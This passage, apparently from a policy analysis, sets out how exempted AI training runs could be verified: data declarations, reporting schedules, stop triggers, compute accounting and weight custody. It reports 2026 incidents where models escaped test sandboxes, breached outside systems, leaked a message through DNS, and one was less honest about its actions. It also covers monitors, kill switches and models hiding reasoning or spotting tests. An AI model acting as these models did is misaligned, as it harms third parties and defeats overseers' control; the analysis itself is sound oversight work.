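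They should also ask where the optimiser came from. If the developer's engineers invented it, they did so to build a better medical model, but it would probably work on any other model too. A twofold gain is worth about seven or eight months of progress at the historical rate. That makes the work restricted research under the website's wording, but under the paper's wording the developer's lawyers could argue that a twofold gain isn't "dramatic", and the draft sets no numerical threshold.

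## Declaring the training data

The medical developer could keep to its declared optimiser, chips and compute budget and still produce a very different model by changing the training data. Before approving the run, the international body would want to know whether the data fits the medical purpose and whether any of it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It would also need to know how much of the data came from other AI models, since training on a stronger model's output can pass that model's abilities on to the new one.

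### A summary, an inventory and the data itself

A developer can describe its data in a public summary or in a confidential inventory for officials. It can also let inspectors read the data under supervision. A summary of the medical run might mention web pages and clinical notes, while an inventory would give the number of tokens in each dataset. Inspectors would have to open the files to discover that a folder labelled "clinical notes" was full of computer code.

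The EU has public summaries of training data and something close to an inventory, the European Commission's Model Documentation Form. On the form, companies record the number of training tokens to two significant figures and describe the data's scope, for instance healthcare or law, in about 200 words. They also explain how they obtained and selected the data, including any models that generated it. The form has no field for the number of tokens from each source.

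MIRI's draft relies on supervised access. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a state to open all the training data to inspectors, but not to list it first. An inspector who found a folder full of code among 10 trillion tokens would have no declaration to check it against.

### What the EU template would reveal

Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market must publish a summary that follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The main aim is to help people exercise their legal rights. For example, a publisher can look for signs that a company trained on its articles, and a user can find out whether a company trained on customers' conversations. The international body would learn little from the template about whether a model is medical, because it was not designed to test that.

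| Part of the template | What the developer states | What the body would learn about the medical run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the text data | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Almost nothing, since 2 billion and 10 trillion tokens fall in the same range |
| Public datasets | Names of those above 3% of all public data of that type | The main web collections, without the tokens from each |
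| Commercially licensed data | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Not even whether the data is medical |
| Other private data | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Perhaps that there are clinical notes |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names, dates, types of content and the top 10% of domains by size | A fair idea of the subjects |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Whether patients' chats with an app went into training |
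| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, or a description if they aren't on the market | Who the "teacher" was, but not how much it wrote |
| Other sources | A description in words | Possibly some of the reinforcement-learning data |
| Illegal content | General measures for removing it | Little about dangerous biology, much of which is legal to publish |

The template's biggest omission is the share of data from each source. An earlier draft, summarised by the legal-news site Mondaq, would have had companies give separate sizes for their public, crawled and user data. The European Commission left the exact mix out of the final version to protect trade secrets. The AI Office (2025) had said in a presentation that the aim was to make companies "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

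An international body deciding on an exemption needs to know how much of each kind of data goes into training. A medical model and a general-purpose chatbot could both learn from web pages, journals, code and clinical notes, and differ mainly in the proportions. The template also requires the least detail about licensed data, which might well include a hospital's notes. Like the EU's technical documentation, the summary comes too late, because it isn't due until the model goes on the market.

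Companies have often given less than the template requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names the web archive Common Crawl but not the version used, and describes the sites OpenAI crawled only by type, such as patent repositories and government resources. It lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, along with unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". It refers to safety filtering without mentioning biology or chemistry.

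Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The lab gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In late August, the AI Office sent binding requests for information to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings under a Californian training-data law were also very general.

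A high grade would also be weak evidence that a run qualifies for an exemption. The lab's method, from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), scores a summary on up to 242 points. The image company Bria AI earned an A for usefulness, although it trains only on licensed data and therefore had little to disclose. A medical developer that licensed all its data could do equally well without revealing how much of it was medical. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that the template's free-text answers made summaries hard to compare, which is a good reason to use numbers and fixed categories in a declaration.

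### The fields an exemption would need

No law or draft agreement sets out a full data declaration for an exempted run. Open Future (2024), a civil-society group, came closest to a proper inventory. Its proposal for the EU template included the total number of tokens and a list of every dataset. The table builds on that proposal and marks as "Inference" any item that no source sets out but that the body would need to judge the run.

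| Field | What the medical developer would declare | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every dataset, its version, its tokens, its share of the run and how many times the model reads it | Open Future for the list and total; the rest is inference |
| Subjects | Shares of medical text, other biology and chemistry, code and general text, for each stage of training | Inference |
| Synthetic data | Tokens, the model that wrote them and the instructions it received | European Commission for the model's name; the rest is inference |
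| Biological and chemical filters | What they remove, how much they removed and how often they make mistakes | Inference |
| Reinforcement learning | The subjects of the tasks, the number of attempts and who or what grades them | Inference |
| Changes during the run | What the developer replaced, when and why, with updated shares | If Anyone Builds It for reporting approved changes; the rest is inference |

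The number of passes through the data matters because a developer could train on 200 billion tokens of medical text five times and count them as a trillion. This is a legitimate way to train, but the data is much less varied than the total suggests. A developer that starts from an existing model should also declare what it knows about that model's data, since the new model inherits the old one's abilities.

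Synthetic data needs its own entry even when its subject is medicine. Suppose a stronger general-purpose model writes a trillion tokens of artificial clinical notes. If they replaced general web pages, the medical share would rise by ten percentage points, but the notes would also carry over some of the stronger model's reasoning. The developer must count the compute for writing them separately, but the body couldn't learn from that figure which abilities they pass on. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-written text or the models that may write it, and checking with software that detects such text. This software makes mistakes, and recent web pages already contain AI-written text that the developer never ordered. The body can fairly require an exact figure for text the developer generated or commissioned, and an estimate for the rest.

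The EU template leaves out AI tools that only clean or enrich data, for example by adding captions to images. The same exception would be risky for exempted training runs, because a developer could have a stronger model rewrite every web page as a worked medical case and call it cleaning. Requiring developers to declare any text that a model substantially rewrote would be safer.

Filtering is particularly difficult for a medical model, because doctors need to know about anthrax and nerve agents. Suppose the 10 trillion tokens make up 10 billion documents, and 10,000 of those, or one in a million, contain seriously dangerous instructions. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 100. If it also wrongly removes one harmless document in a thousand, the developer loses about 10 million, probably including some useful virology. These rates are invented, but they show why the declaration should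 report both kinds of error. Scher notes that outsiders don't usually verify the filtering that developers already do.

In reinforcement learning, an "environment" is the software in which a model attempts tasks, such as a mock hospital records system. The medical developer could include thousands of programming tasks and turn its model into a capable coding agent without adding any code to the pre-training data. The graders also matter, because a stronger model that scores the attempts passes on some of its judgement even if it wrote none of the text.

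Changes during the run also need a breakdown by stage. On day 30 the developer has about 3 trillion tokens left. If it replaced a trillion tokens of web text with code, code would make up a third of the remaining training, but its share of the whole run would rise by only ten percentage points.

### Whether the medical purpose still holds

Suppose the medical developer's 10 trillion tokens consist of 8.5 trillion tokens of general web text, 1 trillion of medical text and 0.5 trillion of code. The developer can reasonably explain that a model has to learn ordinary language before it can understand a patient's complaint, and that there is far less medical text than general text.

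Still, 90% of the training isn't medical. Training on the general text and code alone takes 2.7e24 FLOP, nearly three times the moratorium's limit, so the developer would be training an illegal general-purpose model with some medical data added.

No draft agreement sets a share at which a purpose fails. A sensible rule would be that the part of the run outside the approved purpose must be small enough to be legal without the exemption:

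largest share outside the purpose = compute ceiling ÷ compute budget

For the medical run, that is 1e24 ÷ 3e24, or one third. The developer could use at most 3.3 trillion tokens of general text and code, and the other 6.7 trillion would have to be medical. For a run of 1e25 FLOP, at most 10% of the data could be general. The allowed percentage falls as runs get larger because the same percentage of a larger run is more training on general data.

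The developer will probably reply that it can't find 6.7 trillion tokens of medical text, in which case it should ask for a smaller run. Training on its 1 trillion tokens of medical text and 3.3 trillion of general text would take 1.3e24 FLOP. It could also continue training an existing open model of the same size on the medical text alone. That would take 3e23 FLOP, which would still need an exemption from MIRI's post-training limit, but one a tenth as large as for the full run. Either model might be somewhat worse at medicine than the one the developer wanted. The council could decide that the difference justifies the full run, but it should then recognise that it is permitting a general-purpose model.

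Scher's example of a share-based limit is a rule that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. The half trillion tokens of code in the medical run would just meet that limit. Code is much easier to identify than medical text, which might include a forum discussion of back pain or an advertisement for vitamins. The body would need a written definition of medical text and worked examples, or developers would choose generous definitions of their own.

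Shares also don't measure what a model can do. Scher would therefore combine the limit on code with a maximum score on tests of AI research ability, but acknowledges that no one can yet establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Testing the medical model on programming and other non-medical subjects could reveal that a run with acceptable shares had still produced a strong general-purpose model, but only after that model existed.

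### Private data and 10 trillion tokens to read

At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 57,000 years to read the medical developer's data. Inspectors could instead check the declared shares by drawing 1,000 passages of equal length at random. If code makes up 5% of the data, as declared, about 50 passages should contain code. If 150 do, the declaration is almost certainly wrong.

Sampling works badly for rare hazards. Inspectors would have to examine about 3 million passages to have a 95% chance of finding even one of a kind that occurs once in a million. They would need software to scan all the data on site, and could then read the passages it flagged.

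The developer mustn't be able to prepare the sample that inspectors read. It could divide the data into 100,000 files and lodge a hash of each before training, and inspectors would choose passages only from files that still matched their hashes. As with the code, this wouldn't show that the chips used those files.

Hospitals will worry about patients' privacy, even with the supervision and access logs in MIRI's draft. But in a sample of 1,000 passages, inspectors would see only about 100 from the medical text, and the developer could remove patients' names first. Hospitals could also confirm how many notes they had supplied, which would let inspectors check the inventory without reading more notes.

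Companies object that their data mix is a trade secret. Warso and Gahntz (2024) argue in *How the EU AI Act Can Increase Transparency Around AI Training Data* that trade secrets can't be a blanket excuse, and point out that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data, though it stopped doing so with GPT-4. The objection is also weaker if only a few officials may read the inventory and the body that receives it doesn't pass it on to rival governments.

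The simplest rule for classified data is to keep it out of exempted runs. A military hospital might offer secret records of battlefield injuries for training, but its government would not let a rival's inspector read them. MIRI's draft already makes inadequate access a reason to refuse a run.

Copyright gives developers a reason to lie, because an honest inventory might include a collection of pirated books, and authors' lawyers would want to see it. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current AI training lawsuits appeared in the public summaries. States could encourage honesty by barring confidential inventories as evidence in copyright cases. Authors would reasonably dislike that, although they could still sue using the public summary or anything else they found themselves.

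## Reports during the run and the results that stop it

Once training starts, the international body needs to know whether the run still follows the plan the medical developer declared beforehand, and whether the model has learned to do anything that should stop the run.

### Scheduled reports, change notices and incident reports

A scheduled report is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. The medical developer would state how many tokens and chip-hours it had used, how well the model was predicting text, and how it had scored on the agreed tests. It would also list any incidents since the last report, or state that there were none. A developer that only has to report incidents can keep quiet about one and later claim that it was still investigating. If it has signed a statement on day 17 that there were no incidents, it is accountable if that statement was false.

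A change notice describes a departure from the plan, such as a replaced dataset. The developer should have to wait for approval before making any change other than the small ones approved in advance.

An incident report covers an unplanned event, such as an intrusion into the server that holds the checkpoints, and the developer must file it without waiting for the next scheduled report. Some incidents also require the developer to halt the run. An exemption would have to include both scheduled and incident reports as conditions, since MIRI's draft doesn't clearly require either.

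### How often to report

The simplest schedule follows the calendar. Weekly reporting would give the body six reports on the medical run, and anyone could notice a late one. But the amount of training in a week can vary. If the developer switched to 8-bit arithmetic and doubled the run's speed, each report would cover twice as much training.

A schedule based on compute avoids this. A report after every 10% of the budget would cover 3e23 FLOP and come about every 4.3 days. But this schedule relies on the developer's own count. If the developer left out a fifth of its FLOP, its reports would come every 5.4 days and each would understate the run's progress.

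Equal amounts of compute also don't bring equal gains in capability. The second tenth of the run doubles the model's total training, while the last tenth adds only 11%. OpenAI's first safety framework scheduled tests by doublings for this or a similar reason. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of "effective" compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports short intervals by pointing to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a threefold increase might be enough to change a model's risks.

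Testing at each doubling of compute works badly for the medical run. Starting from 1e22 FLOP, the schedule would have nine tests, five of them in the first two and a half days, when the model can do very little. The last two would fall on days 18 and 37. An 18-day gap is far too long in the part of the run that is legal only because of the exemption.

The schedule can depend on the model's capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for developers not yet at the frontier, a description that fits the medical developer fairly well. The template starts with simple preliminary tests and has separate thresholds for general capability, "pre-hazard" levels and hazardous levels. This saves effort, since a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses doesn't need a month of testing by virologists. But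 somebody has to run the preliminary tests regularly to find out when the more demanding ones are due.

A combination seems best. The medical developer would report every week or every 10% of compute, whichever came first, and include the results of the cheap tests each time. It would run the expensive tests at a few fixed points and whenever a cheap test gave a worrying result.

### When the run has to wait

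Expensive tests are slow, and the model keeps changing while people carry them out:

compute spent before the result = compute per day × days of testing

The medical cluster does 7e22 FLOP a day. If a full evaluation takes 10 days and training continues, the developer uses another 7e23 FLOP, almost a quarter of the run, before the result arrives. The result for the 10% checkpoint would arrive on day 14, with a third of the training done. The 80% checkpoint's result would arrive on day 44, after the run had ended, so the 70% checkpoint would be the last one whose result could still stop the run.

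If the developer halted for 10 days at each of the nine interim checkpoints, the chips would stand idle for 90 days and a 43-day run would take 133. That is a long delay for testing a model that may be harmless, and most of the early tests would yield no useful information.

Two full halts would be more reasonable. The first could come at 1e24 FLOP, on day 14, when the run reaches the limit that applies to everyone else. The second could come at 2e24 FLOP, after another 14 days of training. With a full evaluation at each halt, the run would take 63 days, and the developer could use some of the idle chips for the tests. The finished model would need its own evaluation before anyone used it.

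### What a trigger has to specify

A stop-and-report trigger works only if nobody has to negotiate its meaning after it fires. The exemption therefore has to specify what the developer measures, the threshold, and the margin for error. It also has to specify who halts the run, whom the developer tells and how quickly, and what would allow the run to restart.

Suppose the exemption allows the medical model to solve less than 40% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the model solves 35%, the 95% confidence range is roughly 28% to 42%, so its true success rate might already be above 40%. If the run must halt whenever the top of the range reaches 40%, it halts once the model solves 67 tasks, or 33.5%.

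The model may also improve while the testers are working. If its score rises by three percentage points with every 10% of compute, it will gain about seven points during a 10-day evaluation. The rule becomes:

halt if score + statistical margin + expected gain before the result ≥ threshold

With the extra seven points, the trigger threshold is 54 solved tasks, or 27%. If the developer pauses the run until the result is in, the expected gain is zero and the threshold returns to 67 tasks. A developer that thinks the lower threshold is unfair can therefore choose to pause.

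The table gives possible triggers for the medical run. No draft agreement sets thresholds or deadlines like these, so they are only suggestions.

| Trigger | What would set it off | First report | What would permit a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | More help with dangerous laboratory work than existing open models give | 24 hours | Outside experts retest the model after the developer removes the relevant data or abilities |
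| Cyber | Score on hacking tasks, plus the margins, reaches the threshold | 24 hours | The body approves stronger isolation or a narrower run |
| AI research | Score on research tasks, plus the margins, reaches the threshold | 24 hours | The developer explains the result and the body rechecks the data |
| Unauthorised action | The model tries to reach a network, account or machine outside its task | 1 hour | The developer finds the cause and shows that the fix works |
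| Loss of security | An intruder could have reached a checkpoint, whether or not anything is missing | 1 hour | The developer closes the route and accounts for every copy |
| Budget overrun | Tokens or chip-hours are about to exceed the permitted margin | Before they do | The body approves a new budget |

Biology is the most awkward of these to test in a medical model, because the model needs to know some biology. The test has to cover dangerous work, such as making a virus more transmissible, rather than general medical knowledge. Comparing the model with open models that anyone can download is a sensible way to set the threshold, although the threshold loosens if somebody releases a more dangerous open model. AI research is easier to test because a model for radiology reports has no obvious need to be good at it. The threshold can therefore be low, and a high score would suggest that the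 training data wasn't what the developer declared.

The engineer on duty must have authority to halt the run without first consulting an executive. Under company policies, bad news tends to go up the hierarchy. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind uses internal councils, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. None of these is a public authority, so the developer of an exempted run should tell its own government and the international body. It should tell both at the same time, because a government that hears first may be tempted to withhold the news.

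### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training in 2026 after their models did things nobody had authorised. These halts are the closest thing so far to a trial of stop-and-report triggers, although the companies chose what to stop and when to disclose it.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

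A duty to report would not have helped in that first week, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report. Any trigger based on unauthorised action therefore depends on monitoring that is good enough to detect the action. Disclosure also doesn't undo the harm. Common Dreams quotes David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, as saying he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk, not when it told him about it.

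OpenAI immediately paused research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. The same statement gives another reason for caution, which is that OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities.

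OpenAI then adopted something close to a proper trigger. Its monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The best feature of this rule is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The medical cluster would do about 2.9e21 FLOP in that hour, or 0.1% of its run. The delay therefore hardly matters for the model's training, but it does matter for what a model could do to other people's computers.

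OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely. The medical developer would spend 1e23 FLOP on generating attempts in reinforcement learning, so monitoring them would take about 2e22 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the compute for the whole run, so the developer could hardly object that monitoring takes too much.

The company tested the new system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the designers already knew what this attack looked like.

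A less artificial test came in September, when a model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's DNS settings (DNS is the system that looks up internet addresses) and got a message out to a public chatbot. Business Today says that the software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and OpenAI had disclosed it publicly by 25 September.

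Later that month, test results led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons, which were that the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model. Cancelling a release does not delete the weights, which is one reason a moratorium needs triggers that fire during training.

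Anthropic's halt followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's statement of 31 August described a narrower pause, covering its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. The company also built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

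Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to disclose some of what had happened. At the end of July it reported that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, which Anadolu Agency reports date back to April. Up to about three and a half months may have passed between a breach and its disclosure, though Anthropic may not have known about the breach for much of that time. Anthropic announced its training pause on 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI announced its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

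### Restarting after a halt

OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, during training, when people know less about the model. It admits that nobody can yet make such a case as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

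An exemption could copy several measures from OpenAI's guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists storage that prevents later edits to the records of what agents did, attacks on the test environment using checkpoints from the run itself, and an alert that pages a person and pauses the run automatically. Uneditable records would be very useful to an inspector who arrived a week after an incident. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI decides whether it has followed them.

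By November the company had turned part of this into software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which gives every research job an identifier and checks it each time the job needs output from a model. Once somebody orders a job to stop, the model's output for it ends within 35 seconds. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent need an approved safety case, and if Control Room fails, no job gets any output. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

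Control Room would be of little use during most of the medical run, because it works by blocking a model from generating text, and in pre-training the model only predicts text that already exists. The developer would need a separate switch that saves a checkpoint and stops the cluster.

Deciding when to restart is harder than stopping. Before OpenAI redeployed a long-running model inside the company in July, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. An inspector might have disagreed about one missed case, in which the model logged in to other machines, including some of its owner's, and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some belonging to other employees.

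OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company had never published the standard it applied, so outsiders would learn nothing even if it followed its review process perfectly. The post recommends that companies publish their criteria before each decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since described who reviews models and what protections they need at each stage, and says that a model must pass a safety review to advance to the next one. That is more than OpenAI had offered in August, but it doesn't specify what results a model needs to pass.

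Criteria are also easier to agree on if they are set early. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes "if-then" rules for slowing automated AI research, with thresholds set in advance. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about what AI will soon be able to do, and someone who thinks a dangerous level is decades away loses little by agreeing to stop there. The same reasoning should help with an exemption. A medical developer that is sure its model will never be good at hacking has no reason to resist a rule that stops the run if it becomes so.

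To restart the medical run, the developer should have to explain what caused the halt, show evidence that it has fixed the cause, and get written approval from the international body. It should also state which checkpoint it will restart from. If a biology test fails on day 20 because of a batch of virology papers, removing the papers from the remaining data doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. The developer may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them, and the discarded days would still count towards its budget.

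### What tests during training can miss

These rules work only if tests of a half-trained model are informative, and such tests may understate its abilities. A model that has had only pre-training may fail a test because it hasn't been trained to answer questions. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and models often improve noticeably as they do. A checkpoint from day 29 may therefore look weaker than it would after a few days of training at a lower rate.

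The developer can do that finishing work on a copy. It would lower the learning rate over a short extra run, train the copy to follow instructions, and then test it. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework went further and included training models specifically in dangerous skills before testing them. An extra run of 6e22 FLOP would take the whole medical cluster less than a day. The copy would be more dangerous than the original, so the developer would have to guard it at least as carefully.

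Even then, a low score is weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that these testers didn't find the ability in this copy. A high score is good evidence of danger, so tests during training still give the body grounds to act.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set levels at which they may not proceed. Mythos 5, by contrast, started out wrongly believing that it was in a simulation and, Nolan writes, kept believing this after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do harm it would otherwise avoid, so teaching models to expect tests also carries risks.

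Reading a model's written reasoning helps testers, as long as the reasoning is honest. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to catch. But if the software that grades the model's attempts can see the reasoning, training may reward models that cheat without writing down their plans. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep graders from seeing the reasoning. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the industry's first shared check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't said what result would count as passing.

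False alarms are also a fair objection. Suppose the medical developer runs three tests at each of ten reports, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 79%. Each day of waiting leaves about 49,000 chip-hours unused. A second, more careful test before a long halt would lower the chance of a false alarm, to 26% if it cut the error rate to 1%.

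A developer that pays for every false alarm may make its monitoring less sensitive, which is a more serious danger than idle chips. The international body should therefore approve the monitoring settings before training and require a change notice for any adjustment.

### Incident deadlines in existing law

Three sets of rules give AI companies deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None would cover the medical run. The Code's incident duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the EU presumes above 1e25 FLOP of training compute, and the two state laws apply only above 1e26. The last column of the table shows how much training the medical cluster could do before each deadline.

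| Rules | Incident | Deadline | Training in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 7e22 FLOP |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | 1.05e24 FLOP |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | 2.1e23 FLOP |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 1.4e23 FLOP |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 3.5e23 FLOP |
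| EU Code | Death | 10 days | 7e23 FLOP |
| EU Code | Other serious harm | 15 days | 1.05e24 FLOP |

Fifteen days is much too long to wait for a report on an exempted run, because in that time the medical developer could do more training than the moratorium allows anyone without an exemption. If OpenAI's September incident had counted under SB 53, the report would have been due on 5 October, four days after training resumed. None of these deadlines comes with a duty to halt training.

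The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then a report is of limited use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows the Californian and European rules, applies its risk processes to models it has deployed externally and only sometimes to internal ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki that is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks and said nothing. The company then said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such cases.

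For an exempted run, the reporting period should start with the alert. If it starts when the company concludes that an incident has occurred, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. The developer would halt the run and, within the time set for that trigger, send a short notice of which trigger fired, when it fired and whether the run has stopped. A fuller account could follow within five days. The EU Code then requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, but a 43-day run needs one every few days because the inspectors must decide whether 2,048 idle chips may restart.

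## The final report and the custody of the model weights

After the last training step, the medical developer must send the international body a final report on the run and a custody declaration for the weights. The report can follow a week or two later, to give engineers time to gather the records. The custody declaration should be due the day training ends, because anyone with access could copy the finished model in minutes. No draft agreement sets a deadline for either.

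### Balancing the account

The final report should list each declared figure beside the actual one and explain any difference. Suppose the medical run used 3.3e24 FLOP, 10% over its budget. The model became unstable on day 20, so the developer returned to a checkpoint from about three days earlier, discarding training on 670 billion tokens (2e23 FLOP). The developer also added 330 billion tokens of medical text, which used another 1e23 FLOP.

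| Item | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that shaped the final model | 10 trillion | 10.33 trillion |
| Tokens discarded | 0 | 0.67 trillion |
| Total by the model formula | 3e24 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.1 million | 2.3 million |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Total by the hardware formula | 3e24 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Length of the run | 43 days | 47 days |

The calculation resembles the balance sheet of a nuclear plant:

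unexplained compute = actual − declared − explained changes

In this example, the unexplained compute is 3.3e24 − 3e24 − 2e23 − 1e23 = 0 FLOP. If utilisation was really 42%, the hardware total would be about 3.47e24 FLOP, leaving 1.7e23 FLOP unaccounted for. That is more than MIRI's draft allows for an entire post-training run, so the developer may have trained something else.

An account can balance and still reveal a violation. If the exemption allowed 5% extra on the model figure, permission ran out at 3.15e24 FLOP, on day 45. The report has to cite the approval for the last two days of training. If there wasn't one, the body might require the developer to use the day-45 checkpoint and delete everything produced after it, which is possible only if the developer kept that checkpoint.

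The final report has to account for every checkpoint. A developer that saved one every 12 hours during a 47-day run would have made about 94. The report should list which ones the developer kept, which it deleted and when. It should also cover failed drives that were returned to the manufacturer, since a broken drive may still hold readable weights.

Evaluation results need the same treatment, including tests that the developer abandoned or repeated. If the model's true success rate on hacking tasks is 35% and the developer tests it on five different sets of 200 tasks, the lowest of the five scores will typically be about 31%. A developer that reports only that score would conceal that the model had passed a 33.5% limit at which the run has to stop.

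The remaining entries are the changes to data and methods, each with its approval, and the incidents. The extra medical text raises the medical share of the data from 10% to about 13%. For each incident, the developer should state whether anyone could have accessed a checkpoint, because the answer also affects the custody declaration.

### What MIRI's draft provides after training

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can request the final model and can also require evaluations under Article XIII. Its officials run the evaluations at its facilities or in a monitored cluster. Other governments may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, but they cannot access the model unless its owner agrees. The director-general may release more if that could reduce the chance of human extinction.

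Article XIII covers models trained "within the limits of Article IV". The medical run exceeds the 1e24 FLOP limit, but the exemption clause is also part of Article IV, so lawyers could disagree about whether Article XIII covers the run. The exemption should state that Article XIII applies.

A more serious gap is that neither article clearly lets the body forbid use of the medical model if it turns out to be good at designing viruses but its developer followed every rule. The evaluations are meant to inform changes to the agreement's thresholds. The body can pause a training run over worrying capabilities, but this run would already have finished, and the draft's sanctions require a violation. An exemption should make any use of the model conditional on the final evaluation.

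### The contents of a custody declaration

The draft has no custody rules for model weights. Its closest rules are those for chips in Article V, which let the technical body demand chain-of-custody records when chips move and let inspectors watch the transfer. A custody declaration would adapt these rules to weight files.

| Field | What the medical developer would declare |
|---|---|
| Identity | A hash of every set of weights, including the checkpoints it kept |
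| Location | The building, machine and drive for each copy, including backups |
| Holder | The organisation in physical control, and the owner if different |
| Access rights | The people and programs that can read or run the weights, and who can add to that list |
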